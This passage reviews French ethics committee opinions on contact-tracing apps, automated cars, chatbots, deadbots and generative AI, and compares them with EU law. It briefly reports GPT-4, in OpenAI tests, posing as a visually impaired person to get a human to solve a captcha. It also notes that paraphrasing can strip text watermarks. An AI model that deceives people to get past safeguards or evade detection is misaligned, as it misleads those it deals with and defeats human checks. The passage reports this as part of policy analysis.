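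In 2021 the app also began storing test and vaccination certificates. From August, people needed a health pass to enter cafés and restaurants or take long-distance trains. They could show it on paper or use the app without turning on tracing, so the committee's conditions were still formally met. But many people now had a strong practical reason, unrelated to contact tracing, to install a contact-tracing app. The CCNE had described this kind of change of purpose for data in 2019, but here the software's purpose changed too.

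### Delfraissy's two presidencies

From 13 March 2020 Delfraissy chaired the scientific council that advised the government on Covid-19, including on lockdowns. He was also president of the CCNE, which examined the ethics of such measures. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 65* (2021), he explains that he stepped back from the CCNE and left the vice-president, Karine Lefeuvre, to preside. In July he asked to leave the council and return to the CCNE. Both chambers of parliament wanted to keep the council, so he stayed on and also resumed the CCNE presidency. After that he withdrew from work on particular texts, such as the CCNE's position on the vaccination campaign, which also covered a health passport.

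StopCovid therefore came out while Lefeuvre was standing in for Delfraissy, and TousAntiCovid when Delfraissy held both posts. The recusal he described to deputies concerned the CCNE, but he was also a member of the pilot committee that had set conditions for the app. The scientific council had included digital tools in its April 2020 plan for leaving lockdown. The pilot committee was also tied to the project through Inria, which had helped Delfraissy set up the committee. A committee with fewer ties to the project would have been easier to trust, although the bulletins' conditions were fairly strict and none of this shows that anyone softened them.

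Delfraissy later wrote a foreword to the book by Germain and colleagues. In it, he credits digital technology with helping people follow, understand and control the pandemic, and he counts control over personal data among the ethical questions it raised. He does not mention either app.

At the March 2021 hearing, Jean-Carles Grelier, the deputy who reported on the nomination, told Delfraissy that he had seemed at times both judge and party. Thibault Bazin asked whether an adviser to the government shared responsibility for its restrictions on freedom. Boris Vallaud accepted that recusal was a solution of sorts, but felt that the CCNE's voice had been missing when the country needed it. Delfraissy replied that neither body took decisions, that each role enriched the other, and that he would not leave in the middle of a crisis. He also pointed out that the CCNE had taken positions on patient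 triage, care homes and vaccination, which Lefeuvre had presented.

His point about decisions is correct but does not answer the objection that he led one group of advisers whose advice the other group had to assess. For example, in the activity report for 2021 and 2022, he wrote as president of the CCNE that France's strategy was a form of success and that its limits on individual freedoms were temporary and proportionate. He may be right, but he had helped to design the strategy, and he chaired the scientific council until 31 July 2022.

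### Who drives an "autonomous" car

Automated cars also raise the question of consent, since their sensors record pedestrians and houses along the road, and nobody can ask each passer-by for permission. But the CNPEN's *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021) gives more space to what it means to let a machine drive than to consent. The pilot committee adopted the opinion unanimously in April 2021, with 19 recommendations.

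The committee began with the word "autonomous". In robotics, it describes a machine that carries out its task without human help once programmed, whereas human autonomy means setting one's own goals and choosing freely. The committee feared that the public would confuse the two and imagine a car that decides by itself whom to run over, so it recommended the term "vehicle with automated driving" in legal texts.

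The committee also rejected the French legal term "delegation of driving". Delegating a decision ordinarily means passing on part of the responsibility too, and the committee did not want to put a machine on the same moral or legal level as a human being. Lawmakers kept the term. Berrada (2021), in *Véhicules autonomes, un pas dans la mobilité de demain*, reports that the highway code now has a category for vehicles with "délégation de conduite".

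The committee was right that responsibility must stay with people and companies, but a better name for the cars would probably not change drivers' behaviour very much. People stop paying attention because the car usually drives well without their help, whatever it is called.

The committee's concern about language also shaped its treatment of dilemmas. It discussed the car version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose which people a runaway vehicle will kill, and made no recommendation. It argued that the thought experiment concerns human moral choice and leaves out what determines a real car's behaviour, such as uncertain sensor data and the time left before impact. A car follows algorithms that its designers wrote, so it makes no "decision to kill" and is not a moral agent.

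The committee acknowledged that the car's designers must decide in advance how the software tells people and objects apart and how it selects an action. It listed several possibilities: keeping the cars out of some areas, giving them separate lanes, choosing at random, writing explicit rules into law, or not treating dilemmas as a special case. The committee thought random choice might break the chain of causes leading to the harm, but someone still has to program it. If one path kills one person and the other kills five, choosing by coin toss would kill three on average, when the software could have chosen the path that kills one. Not treating dilemmas as a special case is more defensible, as long as the designers admit that their general rules for avoiding collisions will then determine who gets hurt.

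### Responsibility when control changes hands

On who pays and who faces prosecution, the committee mostly set out French law and its gaps. An ordinance of 14 April 2021 divides criminal responsibility according to who is in control:

| Situation | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| The system is on and working within its conditions of use | The manufacturer, unless it can rebut the presumption |
| The driver chooses to take back control | The driver |
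| The system asks the driver to take over and the driver has not done so by the end of the transition period | The driver |
| The driver ignores police instructions | The driver |
| Nobody is on board to drive and a remote operator supervises | The organiser or operator of the service, while the remote operator answers for their own acts and omissions |

Compensation for victims follows different rules. The committee expected the owner's insurer to pay first and then recover the money from whoever caused the accident, possibly the manufacturer, a supplier or the company running the software. This would spare the victim a long technical dispute. An on-board recorder would show who or what was driving.

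The rules are clear, but they put drivers in a difficult position. Someone who has been reading for an hour becomes criminally responsible shortly after an alert, when they know least about the surrounding traffic. The committee wanted studies of what people can do in this situation before the authorities adapt driving licences. It also wanted private cars to keep a manual mode.

The committee recommended that remote operators be able to take control of shared vehicles at any time, where feasible. But it warned that their attention would drift during long quiet periods, and that several incidents might then happen at once. An operator who has not followed events may do the wrong thing, much as a doctor may sign a result without having time to examine it.

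### Robotaxis and a closed road

In 2021 the committee said that the effect of automated cars on road deaths was still unknown, and it asked manufacturers for trials on a representative scale in different environments. Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, claims that its cars crash less often than human drivers. If that is right, it is a strong argument for delegation, and refusing to allow such cars would lead to more injuries.

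Suppose, though, that several driverless taxis with the same software enter a stretch of freeway closed for construction. Nobody is hurt, and the fleet's average crash rate stays as good as before, but the authorities respond by barring the whole fleet from freeways.

That average can't settle whether the ban is right, because cars with the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day, while human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time. When several cars enter the same closure, remote operators also face the situation the committee feared, in which they have to deal with all of them at once and at freeway speeds. Banning the cars from one type of road is a sensible response to this kind of fault, since they can keep running where the evidence for them is good. The committee listed local bans as a way to avoid trolley-style dilemmas, but they may be more useful against ordinary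 failures, such as a car not recognising a closed road.

Responsibility here would be fairly clear under France's rules. With no driver on board, the organiser or operator of the service would answer for the traffic offence, and a remote operator only for their own part in it. Finding out what went wrong would be harder. The committee complained in 2021 that companies did not publish how their systems work or what their limits are, which restricts independent assessment.

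Other road users can't opt out of sharing the street with automated vehicles. The committee proposed a form of collective consent, with a public consultation before an area admits them. There is little sign of this in Europe. Matagne (2026), in *Reprendre la main sur le véhicule autonome*, writes that commercial services have begun in a few European cities, using only Chinese or American technology, and that there is almost no debate about them. Matagne founded the French mobility company Ecov and has a commercial interest in the subject.

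## Chatbots and generative AI

People who talk with a machine tend to credit it with understanding, feelings and intentions, often while knowing that it is a program. The pilot digital ethics committee called this the projection of human qualities and made it central to its opinions on chatbots (2021) and generative AI (2023).

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA at MIT, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by repeating users' own phrases back to them. The tendency to mistake such an exchange for a human conversation is called the ELIZA effect. The CNPEN's *Ethical issues of conversational agents* (2021) describes users' projection of human traits onto chatbots as spontaneous and usually brief, though it can persist. A human voice or manner of speaking strengthens this projection, but it can occur without any bad intention from the designer.

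Deception requires someone to plant a false belief, for instance by passing a chatbot off as a human employee. Manipulation steers what people do without their noticing, and it can work with true statements. The committee imagined a chatbot that refuses to order fast food for a user who has not exercised enough. It deceives the user if it claims that the restaurant has run out. If it brings up the user's athletic friends instead, every word may be true, and the user may still change their mind without knowing why. The committee called both manipulation, but they need different remedies. Telling users the truth ends a deception, but it may not protect them from the second kind of influence, since some people become attached to a chatbot they know is a machine.

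### The 2021 opinion on conversational agents

The Prime Minister requested Opinion 3 in 2019, and the committee adopted it on 15 September 2021 by a unanimous vote of the members present. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist who works on emotion in speech, and Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher, led the working group. Delfraissy sat on the full committee but not in this working group or the one for the 2023 opinion, so neither text is good evidence of his own views.

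The opinion contains thirteen recommendations on the use of chatbots, mostly for manufacturers and public authorities, and ten design principles for developers. It also lists eleven research questions, because the committee found few scientific studies of how these systems affect their users.

The committee said that anyone talking to a chatbot must be told, clearly and at a suitable moment, that it is a machine. French law did not require this at the time. California had required it since July 2019, but only for chatbots used to sell something or win votes. The committee didn't expect disclosure to be enough, and also asked manufacturers to limit how far they personify their products. It did not want to remove every human trait, since a medical chatbot may work better when patients respond to it as they would to a nurse.

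The committee relied on consent to address emotional influence. If a chatbot's intended use includes influencing behaviour, the manufacturer must tell users and get their agreement, which they can withdraw at any time. The rule's weak point is that it covers only intended influence. The committee explained that developers often measure success by how long people keep talking, and train systems to increase that time. It warned that a system might even learn to insult users if insults kept them replying. A company can do all this without intending to influence anyone's behaviour outside the conversation, and would then arguably not have to ask users for consent.

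The design principles partly fill this gap. Under them, developers should use emotion detection and simulated empathy only as far as the chatbot's purpose requires. The committee urged caution because a "sad" chatbot might deepen one user's depression and relieve another's pain.

CNPEN discussed children mainly as users of talking toys. It wanted public authorities to assess these toys and regulate them according to their effects on language, emotions and cultural development. It also warned that constant contact with a virtual friend could make children dependent. But it treated chatbots in schools as a question for research and proposed no minimum age for companion chatbots.

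### Imitating the dead

The committee gave unusual attention to "deadbots", chatbots trained on a dead person's messages or recordings to imitate that person. A young Canadian man had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to simulate conversations with his dead girlfriend. He reported that the chatbot seemed to perceive emotions.

Unlike a photograph or a recording, a deadbot produces sentences that the dead person never said, and the mourner may wonder whether an odd or hurtful one is a mistake or a message. Consent is also harder to manage than with health data, because the dead cannot withdraw it. The committee wanted a public debate before any legislation, then rules on the person's consent, the reuse of their data, the chatbot's name and vocabulary, and how long it may run.

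A time limit is the most promising of these. The committee described a Japanese robot with a dead person's face that worked for only 49 days, the traditional period of mourning, and only replayed recorded speech. A limit lets people say goodbye and makes it harder for a company to keep profiting from their grief. But it also means a second loss on a fixed date, which some mourners will find cruel.

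### The 2023 opinion on generative AI

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. On 20 February 2023 Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital affairs, asked the CNPEN about generative AI, and it adopted Opinion 7 on 30 June. The opinion, *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), focuses on language models, which learn from huge collections of text and produce a likely continuation of whatever the user types.

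Four months is quick for a committee of volunteers, and the working group heard only seven people, from Google, the model-sharing company Hugging Face, a national computing organisation and the French state. None was a clinician or worked in child protection, although the opinion warns of psychological harm.

The committee worried that nobody might be held responsible for manipulation. Designers cannot foresee everything their systems will produce, so a user may be harmed without anyone intending it. A fluent, confident answer can make people feel incompetent, and an apparently attentive one can lead them to confide secrets. Apparent advice may reinforce an existing psychological condition. As with automated cars, the committee kept responsibility with people and companies. It wanted the companies that provide the underlying models, and those that deploy applications built with them, to be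 legally liable. Moral responsibility would extend to the designers and developers.

The opinion makes 22 recommendations, ten on design and research and twelve on governance. The committee recommends that designers use good training sources, publish the results of standard tests for bias, and filter outputs to reduce projection. It also recommends that they avoid excessive control, which it called "overpolicing", and leave the generated language alone where the risks do not justify changing it. Filtering outputs and leaving language alone conflict in practice, because a filter that stops a chatbot from claiming to miss its user also alters a harmless sentence in a short story.

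The committee proposed that governments create a sovereign research and training centre on AI and society, set up a supervisory agency, and study how the tools affect learning before schools adopt them. It supported publishing models openly, provided their designers assess the risk of misuse.

In a brief section on the environment, the committee wanted a common measure that would cover the manufacture of equipment and data centres, the initial training of a model, and each later request. It cited a Stanford comparison of ten models, which found that providers did not report energy use and emissions consistently. The measure needs all three parts because their shares of the total change with use. For example, if training a model takes as much energy as answering ten billion requests, training dominates the footprint of a system with few users but becomes a small share for one that answers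 a billion requests a day.

### Truth and the absence of meaning

According to CNPEN, language models have no understanding. They process numbers that represent fragments of text and learn which fragments tend to occur together. In the committee's view, meaning comes only from the human reader, who has experience of the real world. The committee used this to explain why the systems produce false statements that sound confident. It gave the example of a text generated by Google's LaMDA, which correctly stated that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had not landed on the Moon, but a few lines later stated that he had brought back lunar rock.

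Both opinions describe the training roughly correctly, but they wrongly present transformers, the networks behind these models, as learning without regard to word order. Transformers receive information about the position of each text fragment, and without it they could hardly distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

The larger problem is inferring from a system's training whether it represents meaning. A training goal determines what a system is rewarded for, but not how the system achieves it. Li and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) by training a small model to continue lists of Othello moves without showing it a board or the rules. The researchers could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its next moves changed to fit the altered board. At least in this small setting,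 predicting text had led the model to represent what the text was about.

AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, and they helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A new proof cannot be copied from the training data. Finding one requires keeping every definition fixed over many steps and choosing useful moves from an enormous number of permitted ones. Much of what teachers call understanding in mathematics is the ability to do exactly this, so "no understanding at all" is now too strong, even if, as the committee could reply, the machine only shuffles symbols and mathematicians supply the meaning.

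The claim is more plausible for words like "grief" or "pain", whose meaning depends partly on having felt something. The committee's ethical conclusion doesn't depend on the claim in either case. A chatbot cannot pay damages or be punished, however well it understands, so people and companies have to answer for it. The warning about errors also still applies, though less to formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line, than to advice given to a lonely teenager, who has no comparable way to check it.

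### Marking machine text

The committee considered it a major ethical problem that human and machine text are hard to tell apart, because readers need to know whether a person takes responsibility for the words. The committee wanted the law to require watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in the output. Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis had argued for watermarks in a paper the year before.

The committee cites a watermarking method by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in which the software uses the preceding fragment of text to divide the vocabulary into two groups, then favours one group when it picks the next fragment. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a program that knows the rule can detect it by counting the favoured fragments. If the groups are equal and the software picks from the favoured one 70% of the time, a text of 200 fragments will contain about 140 favoured ones, a number that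 a human writer would reach by chance less than once in ten million texts. A text of 20 fragments will contain about 14, which a human writer would match or exceed roughly 6% of the time. This is why the committee asked for watermarks only in texts of sufficient length.

The committee also admitted that watermarks can fail. Anyone can ask a second system to rephrase the text, which may break the pattern. The committee wanted watermarks that resist such attacks and that a single tool can detect, whichever company made the system, but it acknowledged that these aims are hard to combine. It also supported open models, yet people who run a model on their own computer can often switch the watermark off. Watermarks will therefore be more reliable for detecting careless use by students than organised propaganda.

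### Emergent behaviour and loss of control

CNPEN defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and small models lack. It considered such abilities hard to predict and asked designers to study them before release, possibly with an independent team that tries to make the model misbehave. It also asked designers to publish the results with the model.

The committee cites Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo for the claim that these abilities arise only in very large models, but their paper mostly argues the opposite. They found that many sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the tests. If a ten-step problem earns a mark only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems, while one that manages 95% solves 60%, so steady progress looks sudden. This is mildly encouraging, since finer tests on smaller models could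 give some warning of what larger ones will do.

Opinion 7 does not discuss losing control of advanced systems. It mentions artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, only to call it an "unattainable" horizon that company leaders use to feed hopes and fears while avoiding concrete problems. The committee was entitled to suspect their motives, but it gave no argument for "unattainable", and the mathematical results make the word look rash. Opinion 3 comes closer to the subject by warning that "uncontrollable agents" might emerge, but the danger it describes comes from people who treat a chatbot as responsible, not from anything the system might do to escape its operators.

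One of the committee's examples deserved more attention. In tests that OpenAI reported, GPT-4 posed as a person with poor eyesight to get someone online to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. The committee described this as creating the illusion of a lie. There may have been no intention behind it, but the false statement helped the system get past the captcha. Projection explains how observers describe the event but does not address the safety problem.

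### Character.AI

Character.AI let users talk with invented characters that remembered them and answered with apparent feeling. Families sued the company over the deaths of underage users, and it announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026).

In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had talked for months with a chatbot character based on a television series, in an app that displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up. A suicide rarely has a single cause, and no court decided what part the chatbot had played, because Google and the app's developer agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families. But the case fits the committee's 2021 warning that users may still project human traits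 onto a chatbot after being told what it is. Hayes similarly argues in *Concevoir des agents conversationnels d'IA plus sûrs* that these systems imitate human conversation well enough to shape young people's trust and emotional attachment.

The committee's main safeguard against simulated emotion would have done little in this case. It requires the emotion to be proportionate to the product's purpose, but a companion chatbot's purpose is emotional. Someone has to judge the purpose itself and decide whether to offer such a product to a 14-year-old at all. The company did not end open-ended chats for under-18s until late 2025.

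The bankruptcy also bore out the committee's concern about conversation records, for which it had sought special rules in both opinions. People confide more when they feel understood, and the records can outlast the company. *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (TechSpot, November 2026) describes the resistance to treating these records as an asset. When Character.AI announced the auction result in December, it said that user data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

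### What EU law adopted

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Several of its rules match what the committee had asked for:

| The committee's request | EU law |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are talking to a machine | The AI Act requires it, unless it is obvious |
| Watermark generated text | Providers must mark generated content so that software can detect it |
| Obtain consent for deliberate influence | The act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but has no general consent rule |
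| Treat generative AI on the market as high-risk | Rejected as a general rule |
| Test models before release and publish the results | Adversarial testing is compulsory for the most powerful models, but full publication is not |
| Measure the environmental footprint | Many model developers must document energy use for regulators |
| Regulate deadbots | The act has no specific rules |

The overlap does not prove influence, since the Commission's draft of April 2021 already contained the duty to disclose, five months before the committee adopted Opinion 3. Influence is more plausible for watermarking, because the committee called for it during the negotiations.

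The committee's biggest defeat concerned the high-risk category, which carries the strictest duties for legal products. CeSIA, a Paris-based AI safety organisation, notes in *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* that this status is reserved for certain critical fields. A general companion chatbot therefore faces transparency rules and the ban on harmful manipulation, but usually no full assessment before launch. CeSIA also reports that the Commission is postponing the duties for sensitive uses such as policing from August 2026 to December 2027.

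Liability law has moved partly in the committee's direction. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but a revised directive on defective products, adopted in 2024, covers software and medically recognised psychological harm. This would help a family in a case like Garcia's. The family would still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, although courts can ease the burden of proof in complex cases.

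### The 2026 report on vulnerability

On 20 February 2026 the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, had the national council on AI and digital technology set up a commission on generative AI and vulnerability. The psychiatrists Amine Benyamina and Raphaël Gaillard chaired it with the computer scientist Serena Villata. Villata and another member, the lawyer Célia Zolynski, had worked on Opinion 3. The CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables* notes that Villata now belongs to the permanent digital ethics committee.

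*Protéger sans empêcher*, published by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique on 10 November, draws on 55 hearings, including with health professionals and child protection groups. It treats projection less as a feature of human psychology than as something companies can exploit for money. It blames excessive human likeness and flattery for emotional dependence, and concludes that users and their families should not carry the burden of protection.

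Some of the report's evidence is weak. Its summary states that 92% of adolescents say they spend more time on these tools than they would like, which shows regret but not dependence. It also cites MIT researchers for a 55% fall in "cognitive amplitude" when people write with a chatbot. That study measured connections between brain areas in a few dozen people while they wrote essays, so it provides little evidence about lasting ability.

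The commission made 18 recommendations. Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) reports that they include strict limits on excessive flattery and human likeness from the design stage, and AI education from an early age. Consumer systems would also have to pass an assessment by experts from several disciplines before going on sale. This is closer to how Europe treats medical devices than the committee's 2021 approach, which mostly asked manufacturers to inform users and restrain themselves.

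Such a test could have caught a companion app that encouraged a distressed child to keep talking. It is less likely to detect an attachment that takes months to form, or one that appears after an update changes how the character behaves. To detect these attachments, regulators would need to follow users after launch and have access to some of the intimate conversations that the committee wanted to protect.
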